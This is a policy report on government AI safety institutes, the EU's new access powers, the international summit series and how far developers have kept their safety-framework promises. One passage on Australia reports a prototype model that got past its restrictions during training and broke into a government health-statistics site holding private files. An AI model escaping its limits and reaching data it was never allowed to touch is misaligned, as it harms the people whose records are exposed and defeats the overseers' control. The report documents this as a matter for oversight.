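| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Tested an earlier version before release | No public record |

There is also no public record of the AI Office itself testing any of these models, or of what happened to OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5 Cyber. This is only weak evidence that the office has not tested any, because it could have tested one confidentially.

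The public record doesn't show that the Commission compelled Anthropic to give ENISA access. The access came 39 days after enforcement began, but Anthropic had made its offer in May, before the Commission had its new powers, and Washington had since eased its restrictions. Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and Article 92 gives its powers to the AI Office, not to ENISA. Anthropic may still have wanted good relations with the Commission, which would soon be able to fine it.

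### What if a developer keeps its model out of Europe?

The law should matter most when a developer no longer wants to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic risked no penalty in Britain by withholding models from AISI, but they would risk a fine if they refused a formal EU request for access to a model on sale in Europe. Articles 92 and 101 contain no exception for a company whose home government would prefer it to refuse. The Commission has at least five years to impose the fine, so it could penalise a 2026 refusal in 2031, under a different American president.

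A binding export order from Washington would be harder to overcome than a request, because the developer would have to break either American or European law and would probably obey the government that could shut it down. The Commission could fine the company or restrict its products in Europe, but it couldn't force the company to provide access to the model. An EU official admitted to AFP that the trouble over access to Mythos could happen again.

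A developer could also avoid the problem by not releasing the model in Europe, or by releasing it there later. By delaying the European release a few weeks, the developer could launch in the United States before the AI Office had a clear right to test anything. No developer is publicly known to have done this to escape an evaluation. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, but the AI Act is unlikely to have been the reason, because Anthropic also excluded Britain, which has no such law.

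A company with a mass-market chatbot would lose a lot of revenue by staying out of the EU's 27 countries. A developer that plans to give a model only to a few dozen approved partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would lose much less. Developers restrict models in this way because they consider them dangerous, so the Commission's legal power may be weakest over the models that its testers most need to see early.

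The Commission must also be willing to use its powers against American companies. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the bloc would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Four months into enforcement, the Commission had sent its questions but, as far as is publicly known, had not used Article 92 to demand access to any model.

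## Later institutes and their international network

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia also have institutes, but none of these countries is home to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their testers can see those companies' closed models early only if the company consents. Otherwise, they must rely on what another institute tells them. Japan and Australia help test the early-mover claim, because Japan founded its institute three months after Britain did, while Australia announced one two years after Britain. Yet both countries got Anthropic's Mythos in the same round of access in June 2026, though the publicised recipients were cyber defenders, not the institutes.

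### Five institutes compared

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues grouped Japan's institute with the British and American ones as a "first wave". Japan had placed its institute under its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Singapore gave the role to an existing research body, and Canada had promised money but published few details. South Korea and Australia were not on their list.

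| Country | Start of the institute | Published money | Has it tested an unreleased frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Unclear in 2024 | Probably: Anthropic speaks of "early access" but names no model |
| Singapore | May 2024 | $37 million in 2022, before the centre became an institute | Unconfirmed |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Unconfirmed |
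| South Korea | By November 2024 | $7.2 million over four years, for one research programme | Unconfirmed |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, running by July 2026 | A$29.8 million over four years | Unconfirmed, though it tests frontier models |

Any of these institutes whose testing is "unconfirmed" may still have tested a model confidentially, as AISI probably did with Gemini Ultra long before anyone said so publicly.

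Australia's plans are unusually well documented because the government released its internal papers under freedom-of-information law. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the institute as a branch of the department with no statutory powers. It has four teams, one each for testing models, tracking emerging risks, advising agencies and keeping in touch with regulators.

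Australian officials planned to start in-house testing of frontier models by 30 April 2026. They may have missed that date, since the department still described the institute as "currently being established" on 25 May. The institute was running by July, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible, said it had begun testing "frontier AI models with technical partners" in its first month (Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*). He did not say whether the models were unreleased. The Australian AI Safety Institute names two such partners, the Australian Signals Directorate (the intelligence agency that handles cyber defence) and CSIRO (the national science agency).

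Australia's institute has a small budget, averaging about A$7.5 million a year. Britain's gets the equivalent of about A$120 million, 16 times as much, and at a Senate hearing an independent senator, David Pocock, asked why Australia was spending so much less (Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*). The industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the investment was substantial and that the institute would get stronger over time. The institute has still hired experienced people, including, according to Charlton, former staff of AISI and Google DeepMind.

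Araujo and colleagues wondered whether a second wave of institutes, perhaps led by France, would give more weight to innovation. Australia's institute looks more like those of the first wave. It is a technical government body that focuses on safety and has no regulatory powers. The two original institutes, in Britain and the United States, have changed more, since neither still has "safety" in its name.

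### What the developers have agreed to

Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, before Australia's institute had opened. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes the document as a statement of "shared understanding and intent", which is weaker wording than a contract's. Anthropic says it will share findings about new capabilities and risks with the institute, take part in joint evaluations and do research with Australian universities.

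Anthropic compares its arrangement with Australia to those with the American, British and Japanese institutes, where it says "early access" has helped governments form an independent view of AI. This is the best evidence that Japan's institute has seen unreleased models, but it is the company's own description, and "early" could mean after the first customers though before a general release. Australia may not get the same access, because Anthropic does not include it in what it lists for Australia.

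Japan's arrangement evidently didn't give it initial access to Mythos Preview. Until June 2026, Anthropic had given the model only to the American and British governments, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. It then added organisations in 15 more countries, including Australia and, according to the Financial Times, Japan and South Korea. They were given access to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, not to test the model's safety. The Australian Signals Directorate could in principle share what it learns with its partner institute, but nobody has said that it does.

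The US government helped arrange Japan's access to Anthropic's model. Japan's finance minister recalled in Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent visited Tokyo in May and said access would come within two weeks. Since Tokyo heard this from the US Treasury, Japan's early institute was probably not the deciding factor for Anthropic.

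### A network that dropped "safety"

The institutes' main forum grew out of a statement of intent at the Seoul summit of May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as host and chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch lists ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

Countries could join the network without an institute. Australia became a founding member a year before it announced its own institute, with CSIRO contributing A$2.2 million a year of research on AI-generated content. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year on the same subject, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that Australia and Canada led the network's work on it. Australia therefore had some say over a shared research agenda before it had an institute, which counts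 against the idea that a country had to found one early to have influence, at least within the network.

At their first meeting, the members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, repeated over time and reproducible. Few would object to these principles, but they do not specify which models to test or how to test them.

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The network's founding mission was to build a common understanding of safety risks and how to reduce them. Its new mission is narrower and focuses on how to measure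 what advanced AI can do. This may have helped keep the Trump administration in the group, because a government can support better measurement without agreeing that AI is especially dangerous. Neither the UK nor the US government has given that as the reason for the change.

Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time and runs its meetings, but much of the members' joint text seems to have started in Washington. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST says that the preliminary consensus reached there reflected many of the centre's own efforts, such as its draft guidance on automated tests. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, having completed their first joint guidance, which builds on NIST's AI 800-2, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

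### Why two testers can disagree about one model

American, British and Singaporean experts ran the network's first joint test, which it completed in time for the San Francisco meeting. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone could download, so they didn't need early access. They examined three things:

- general academic knowledge;
- "closed-domain" hallucinations, where a model is given a text to work from and adds claims that the text doesn't support;
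- performance in several languages.

The most useful result NIST reported was that small differences in method, and in how testers optimised the model, could affect the scores. If one institute phrases a question differently, allows more attempts or marks a half-right answer more generously, the same model could look stronger in one country than in another, even when both teams are competent.

Computing power adds to the problem. AISI later found that raising the usual limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changed its measured ability and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. An institute with a small budget might therefore underestimate a model because it could not afford to run it for long. Even Britain and the United States, working together on o1, published different scores for the same cyber tasks.

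The pilot was meant to prepare for larger exercises before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Australian institute says it has since contributed to tests of how AI works across languages and of the risks from AI agents. According to AISI, the agent exercise took place in July 2025 and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. These exercises suit an international group because Kenyan or Japanese testers can notice failures in their own languages that an English-speaking team would miss, and can do so on a model that is already public.

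The 2026 guidance addresses the problem the pilot exposed. It recommends that evaluators define a test's purpose before choosing the questions, and pay attention to the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria for scoring them. It also covers how to draw out a model's best performance, what to log and how to find bugs. If institutes follow it, a Canadian result should be easier to compare with a Korean one, but it won't help when only one institute has been allowed to run the model.

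### What Britain shares with Australia

An institute that lacks access can ask a partner that has it what it has found. Australia formalised such an arrangement on 25 May 2026, when Charlton and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a memorandum in Canberra. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: sharing information on new capabilities, risks and testing practice; doing joint research; and supporting the international network. The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the two institutes may exchange staff.

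The exchange of staff and methods may be as useful to Australia as the findings. Someone who has spent six months on AISI's cyber tests will know which ones fail and why, which published guidance rarely explains. AISI has also released its testing software and, in June 2026, parts of the research tools behind its evaluations, so a new institute doesn't have to build everything itself. Charlton said AISI's experience would "flow directly" into Australia's institute.

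Neither government's summary mentions sharing developers' models or unpublished test results, or sets out confidentiality terms. Britain's April 2024 agreement with the United States went further by covering access to models. Australia may still be able to see British results. AISI shared its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Americans, so institutes can share findings with other countries, at least when the developer doesn't object.

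Still, there are good reasons to expect gaps in what the institutes share. AISI gets models through voluntary agreements and would probably need a developer's permission to pass on proprietary details. Some material is also risky to share, even with partner institutes. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but favoured withholding chemical, biological and cyber datasets and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. This material could be misused, and sharing it could also lead to contamination, in which test questions leak into the data that companies use to train models. A later model may then score well because it has already seen the answers.

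An institute that relies on a partner also depends on that partner's access to models. Less than four months after Australia's new agreement began, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, so Britain had no pre-release findings on that model to share.

### Work that doesn't need early access

Some later institutes have chosen subjects where they can contribute without seeing a model before release. Singapore's institute has written a paper for the network about testing AI systems rather than models. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's data, filters and software, and it can fail in ways that the model alone would not. The paper recommends realistic test environments, representative data, and measures that record both the result and how the system reached it. This testing often can't begin until businesses have built something with the model, so starting late is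 only a small disadvantage for the institute.

Australia's institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study what happens when many AI agents interact. One agent may pass false information or a malicious instruction to the next, which can cause harm even if no single company has done anything wrong. With Australian and British support, CSIRO leads a second project on how people can check the work of very capable systems.

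These projects could build an institute's reputation and perhaps make developers more willing to listen to it, but the Australian government won't learn from them whether a model due out next month can break into a hospital network.

### Australia turns to the law

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got past its restrictions during training and broke into a section of an Australian government health-statistics site that held private files. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The agreements with Anthropic and Britain couldn't have helped much, since the model belonged to another company and was still in training.

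On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies operating in Australia allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the institute would supply technical expertise. The announcement did not include a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for which models the rules would cover. It reversed the government's earlier move away from mandatory rules, when the institute replaced an advisory body that was expected to develop them.

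The EU had already had comparable powers for three months when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space". Australia can still be early to regulate despite founding its institute late, and it has some leverage because OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney.

A parliamentary committee went further than the government's outline. It wants evaluators embedded in the laboratories with "employee-like access", and it suggests that companies training their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of institutes (Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026)). Australia would then not have to pay to post its own testers to California, and the network's findings would have legal weight for the first time. But some member of the network would need employee-like access, which goes well beyond what AISI or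 the American centre is publicly known to have.

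## Bletchley Park and Seoul: summits built around testing

At the second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to build an international network of the institutes, following up a statement on testing that Britain had arranged six months earlier at Bletchley Park. Britain had a large say over both agendas, but its institute could have had little influence on the first, because Britain only launched it on that summit's last day.

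### A programme about frontier models

Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023 that Britain would host the first summit. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says Britain had "considerable license" to develop an agenda that suited its national goals.

Sunak's government used that freedom to concentrate on frontier models. In late October it published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, about misuse, harm to society and loss of human control. Two companion papers looked ahead to 2025 and 2030. Another paper, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, listed practices that developers could adopt, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and deciding in advance what to do if they found any. The government had therefore set out its view of the risks and possible remedies before delegates arrived.

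The first day followed the same outline. The notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) begin with a roundtable on misuse. Other groups discussed unpredictable advances, loss of control and the effects of building frontier models into society. The government's AI taskforce had prepared ten-minute demonstrations on these subjects.

More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and researchers thought this programme was too narrow. In an open letter, they called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their criticism had merit, since AI was already affecting hiring and policing. But a narrow programme made it easier to reach a specific agreement in two days, and Britain wanted one on testing.

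### The argument over China

Britain's invitation to China caused a row in Sunak's party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw it, arguing that the Chinese government saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak defended the invitation in a speech on 26 October, saying that a serious AI strategy had to include at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

China attended the summit, and on 1 November it agreed to the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. It did not take part in the next day's session on testing, which included only ten countries, the EU and ten companies. This arrangement let Sunak include China in the summit without giving it any part in plans to test unreleased Western models. Seventeen other countries that had agreed to the declaration, including India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, were also absent from the testing session.

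### Two texts from two days

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is much broader than the summit's programme. The countries begin with AI's benefits for health, education and the climate, and they mention fairness, bias and privacy before they reach frontier models. They then agree that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or fail to control them. Among other measures, they say that developers should test models for safety and that governments should have tools for testing. The declaration doesn't mention institutes, nor does it say anything about governments testing models before release.

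The second day's text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is about little else.

| | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Testing statement, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | Ten countries, without China, and the EU |
| Companies | None | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI |
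| Subject | AI's benefits and risks, especially at the frontier | Testing the next generation of models |
| When testing should happen | Across a system's life, with no mention of release | Before and after deployment |
| What governments undertake | To build a shared scientific understanding and their own risk-based policies | To see that outsiders evaluate models, invest in public testers and share results where they safely can |
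| Form | Joint declaration | Statement by the British chair of what the participants had agreed |

The official list has one more company than the nine that the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, because it includes xAI.

Sunak said at the end of the summit that governments shouldn't rely on companies "to mark their own homework" (Axios, *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, 2023). The UK government presented the testing statement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging their models' safety. The agreement is non-binding, and much of it is tentatively worded. For example, governments plan to invest "depending on their circumstances".

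In the 2023 statement, governments recognised a role in seeing that external evaluations take place for models "developed within their countries", a clause that looks more important now than it probably did then. Since most frontier models come from American companies, it gave Washington the main role and left Britain to work alongside it. Countries where a model is only deployed keep their duty to protect their citizens, and other governments plan to share test results with them, but the statement doesn't promise them access to the model itself. In September 2026, an American official justified reviewing new models before British testers do by saying "they're American companies". Britain had accepted a similar argument at its own summit, but nothing in the 2023 statement entitles a home government to keep other testers out.

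### Which came first, the institute or the summit?

Britain's taskforce came before the summit, and the institute came out of it. The dates for the taskforce are from Araujo and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Britain announces a taskforce on the most advanced models |
| May–June 2023 | Three developers promise it early access; Sunak announces the summit |
| September 2023 | The government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce |
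| 26 October 2023 | Sunak says that Britain will set up a safety institute |
| 1 November 2023 | The United States announces its institute; countries agree to the declaration |
| 2 November 2023 | Leaders and companies discuss testing; Britain launches its institute |
| 5 February 2024 | Britain's institute says it has begun testing unreleased models |

The British government, which chaired the summit, described the institute in the testing statement as "its contribution to this collaboration". The institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, so at Bletchley it still had to build its tests and had no results to present.

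The taskforce has a better claim to have shaped the agenda. Sunak had been asking developers for early access since May, and the summit extended that request to more companies and countries. But the taskforce started with so few AI researchers that it can't have shaped the agenda through technical authority. Britain had money, a promise from three companies and, as host, the right to write the programme.

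Britain's head start over the United States seems small. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute on 1 November, as CSIS reported, six days after Sunak's speech and a day before Britain formally launched its own. According to Axios, she said the institute would put into practice the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST had published months earlier. Joe Biden had signed his executive order on AI that week.

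Washington therefore had its own materials and its own reasons to act. Still, Araujo and colleagues write that people usually credit Britain with the idea of an AI safety institute and believe its preparations for Bletchley heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes. Both accounts could be right if the summit gave Washington a deadline and a type of institution to copy, while NIST provided most of the content.

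### The scientific report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an international report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023). Sunak had proposed something similar in his October speech, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

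AISI provided the secretariat, the staff who organise the writing and reviewing. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, later shared that work. Participating governments nominate experts to a panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and his fellow writers decide what the report says.

An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full report came out shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit. Shorter updates come out between editions.

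This gave Britain an indirect way to influence summits that other countries ran. A new host can change the programme, but delegates still receive a long report on the capabilities and dangers of the most advanced models, the focus Britain set in 2023. In Seoul, leaders said they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies where appropriate. The reports have also followed up on promises made at an earlier summit. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the November 2025 update, counted the companies that had adopted safety frameworks, and the 2026 edition considered whether those frameworks worked.

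Britain has modest control over all this. A secretariat can affect deadlines, staffing and perhaps which questions get the most pages. It can't make a summit host put the findings on the agenda, and the findings come with no policy recommendations for ministers to accept or reject.

### South Korea and Britain share the chair

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the leaders who agreed to the declaration. They came from the same ten countries, plus the EU, that had joined the testing session at Bletchley. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, says China "refrained from signing" the declaration. The hosts may never have asked China to sign, since it did not belong to that smaller group.

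Ministers from a wider group met on the second day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. They were to work on the thresholds over the following months, with the next summit due in France.

South Korea broadened the summit's agenda beyond safety. The Seoul Declaration also covered innovation and inclusivity, and 14 companies made a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits. Six of the 14 were Korean, including Samsung and Kakao. The Korea Times (2024) reported that South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the companies would also label AI-generated content with watermarks.

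South Korea hosted a summit and added to the agenda before it had a safety institute. In its debrief on Bletchley, CSIS had named South Korea and France as the next hosts and called them credible because they defended global norms. It did not cite technical skill in testing.

The Seoul summit is weaker evidence on whether a country without an institute could have set a testing agenda alone, because Britain co-chaired it. Both governments secured the companies' safety commitments, and the statement on cooperation between institutes refers back to the testing session at Bletchley. The additions that look most Korean (innovation, inclusivity and the business pledge) did not require anyone to test a model.

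In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, ten countries and the EU expressed an ambition to develop an international network. They said they might share information about models, create tests together and monitor incidents, but did not promise one another's institutes access to any model.

The UK government pointed out that the United States, Japan and Singapore had all created institutes since Britain launched "the world's first", and a British minister spoke of a "Bletchley Effect", according to another government release. The dates are consistent with British influence, but also with all four governments reacting to the same rapid progress in AI, and Britain had an obvious interest in taking the credit.

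### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online collection of AI policy documents, lists them:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
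- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- China: Zhipu.ai

Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the summit's main promise to the public even though the Chinese government had not joined the leaders' declaration.

Each company's central promise is to set a threshold at which a severe risk from its models would be "intolerable" unless reduced. The company agrees to explain how it chose the threshold and give examples, to assess whether a model has reached it or how close it is, and to decide in advance what to do if a model reaches it. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company agrees not to develop or deploy the model.

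A company might set its limit at the point where a model gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. If its tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous questions, and not go ahead with the model if it judges that the remaining risk is still too high.

Every company had to publish a safety framework explaining all this by the summit in France. The text allows a company to change its approach later if it publishes the changes and its reasons.

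The scheme's weakness is that the company chooses the threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it. The commitments ask companies to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Under a literal reading, a company could comply by saying that no government takes part. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Bengio welcomed the promises but thought regulation would have to follow.

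The text also gives priority to a company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. Home governments may help set thresholds and receive details that the company keeps from the public. Other public bodies can evaluate models if the home government deems them appropriate. Under that wording, AISI has no claim of its own to evaluate an American developer's models. Britain accepted this in a document it announced itself, so the commitments did little to protect the access it was seeking.

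Much of the content came from the companies. The commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Britain and South Korea had more influence over the other signatories, which now had to produce similar frameworks by a fixed date.

### How far the companies kept their word

The deadline was 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.ai from China also signed, as MLex (2025) reported. That brought the total to 20 developers.

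The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, graded the original 16 companies. It found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment and gave six of them an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, used a simpler test, whether a company had published a framework for severe risks, and kept a running list in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

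| Date | Published a framework | Had not | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 11 of 20 | Seven, plus IBM and Samsung, which had published something narrower | METR |
| December 2025 | 12 of 20 | Six, plus IBM and Samsung | METR |
| September 2026 | 12 developers | No company-by-company count | Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision* |

The deadline probably prompted some companies to publish frameworks. Three developers had them when the Seoul summit took place, and 11 had them within a year. Progress then almost stopped, with Nvidia the only developer added between METR's two lists. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, still counted 12 developers nine months later, though he may have missed one that had published very recently, because his study follows companies already known to have published.

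The six without a published framework in December 2025 were 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also noted that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. The commitments apply only to systems that match or exceed the most advanced, so some of the six could argue that they no longer build such systems. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, would struggle to argue this because the British and American institutes both chose to assess its GLM-5.2 in 2026. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework, so it may have an unpublished one.

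Nine of the 11 American companies that signed have published frameworks, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere (Naver, Cohere and G42). This may be because most of the leading developers are American and several of them already had such policies, so it isn't good evidence that pressure from Washington caused the difference.

Publishing a framework is also easier than writing one that would constrain the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept them. Some frameworks were more complete by July 2026, but the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wrote in its comparison of developers,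 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that they still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

Outsiders cannot yet say with much confidence whether the companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standard external audit exists and that public information is scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) recorded that Anthropic and xAI had largely put their frameworks into practice, but it relied on the companies' own survey answers.

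Zhu studied how companies revise their frameworks by comparing 12 pairs of successive versions from seven developers and tracing each commitment from the old text to the new. About three-quarters of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. For eight of the pairs, the company had published an account of its changes, and Zhu checked whether readers could learn from it what had changed and in which direction. In 64% of cases they could not. The figure falls to 30% if the account only has to name the general type of commitment affected.

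Claude models did the first coding of these changes and all the independent checks, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. The checks quite often differed on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% is less certain than the finding that most changes loosened commitments. Loosening a commitment does not in itself break the Seoul promise, which allows companies to revise their approach. But the companies also promised to explain their changes in public, so loosening a commitment without telling readers is harder to reconcile with that promise.

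Parts of the promise have since become law in the EU and California. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and to publish any significantly changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Zhu found no drop in unexplained changes after California's law took effect in January 2026, though he had only eight pairs of documents to compare.

One of the changes he found concerns government testing. An early version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's list of 12 changes omits this one. OpenAI has continued to give AISI unreleased models, including GPT-6 Astra, but its framework no longer commits it to doing so.

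## Paris and New Delhi: hosts that changed the agenda

Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready before the next summit, in France, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) called this a key next step for the series. But the statement that 58 countries signed in Paris in February 2025 doesn't mention thresholds, and the declaration from New Delhi a year later doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". France and India were not among the first countries to found an institute, yet each moved the summit towards its government's priorities.

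### From "safety" to "action"

France began by changing the summit's name. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* takes "action" to mean the adoption of AI, in place of an exclusive focus on safety. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* attributes the new priorities partly to governments adjusting to Donald Trump's election. That may explain the mood in Paris, but the name was chosen more than five months before the election. The Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in the text published by the Australian government, already refers to an upcoming "AI Action Summit" in France.

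The programme was also well under way by November. According to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025), more than 800 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups had taken part in working groups that began meeting in summer 2024. A steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions advised the organisers. The summit had five themes:

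- AI for public services and the common good
- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- global governance

Safety testing was part of "trust", one of five themes. France's three stated objectives were to give many people access to independent, safe and reliable AI, make AI less harmful to the environment, and make global AI governance effective and inclusive.

India co-chaired the Paris summit, which gave it a say in the agenda a year before hosting its own. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the Indian official Singh and the French official Verdier, describes a working group the two led for seven months, with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group listed what AI governance needed, from technical standards to public policy, with safety frameworks as one item on the list.

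Much of the main program in Paris was about money. CEPA's *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety* says the summit became a contest over who could pay for computing power and bring AI into industry. The European Commission presented its InvestAI plan, and France announced a commitment of €109 billion. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* called the event a successful fundraiser and a chance for President Emmanuel Macron to present a third way between American and Chinese leadership. It also compared the format to the UN's annual climate conferences. The comparison fits because participants came from more than 100 countries, while Britain had invited 28 governments to Bletchley Park.

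The other large addition to the agenda was the environment. France, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Environment Programme started a coalition for sustainable AI, according to UNEP. The summit also produced an observatory on AI's energy use, set up with the International Energy Agency, and a network of national observatories on work.

### A statement without Britain or the United States

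The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada sets six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation. The countries that signed it commended the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as disinformation. Nine months earlier, ministers in Seoul had been much more specific, naming biological and chemical weapons and models that evade human oversight.

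Governments had little chance to change this text in Paris. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every EU delegation had approved it by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. After that, Britain and the United States would have had trouble reopening the wording if they had tried.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit's statement (Business Standard, 2025). CEPA gives two objections, that the statement would slow innovation and that it did not do enough on security, but does not say which government raised which. The innovation objection seems to be American, since the US vice president, JD Vance, used the summit to criticise Europe's "excessive regulation" and to warn against cooperating with China, which did sign. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that same week, so the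 security objection seems to be British. But security was probably not its only reason, because the British government also wanted American investment and good relations with Trump.

Eight of the ten founding members of the institutes' international network signed the statement in Paris. Britain and the United States, which had set up the first institutes, did not. Despite their standing in testing, they did not get a text they were willing to sign, and France published the statement without them.

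### France's institute

France launched its institute, INESIA (the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI), on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) explains that INESIA has no legal personality of its own, because the government did not create a new organisation. It joined up four existing ones:

| Member | What it brings |
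|---|---|
| ANSSI | The national cybersecurity agency |
| Inria | The national research institute for computer science, which leads the research programme |
| LNE | The national testing laboratory, with more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems behind it |
| PEReN | A government centre of expertise on regulating digital platforms |

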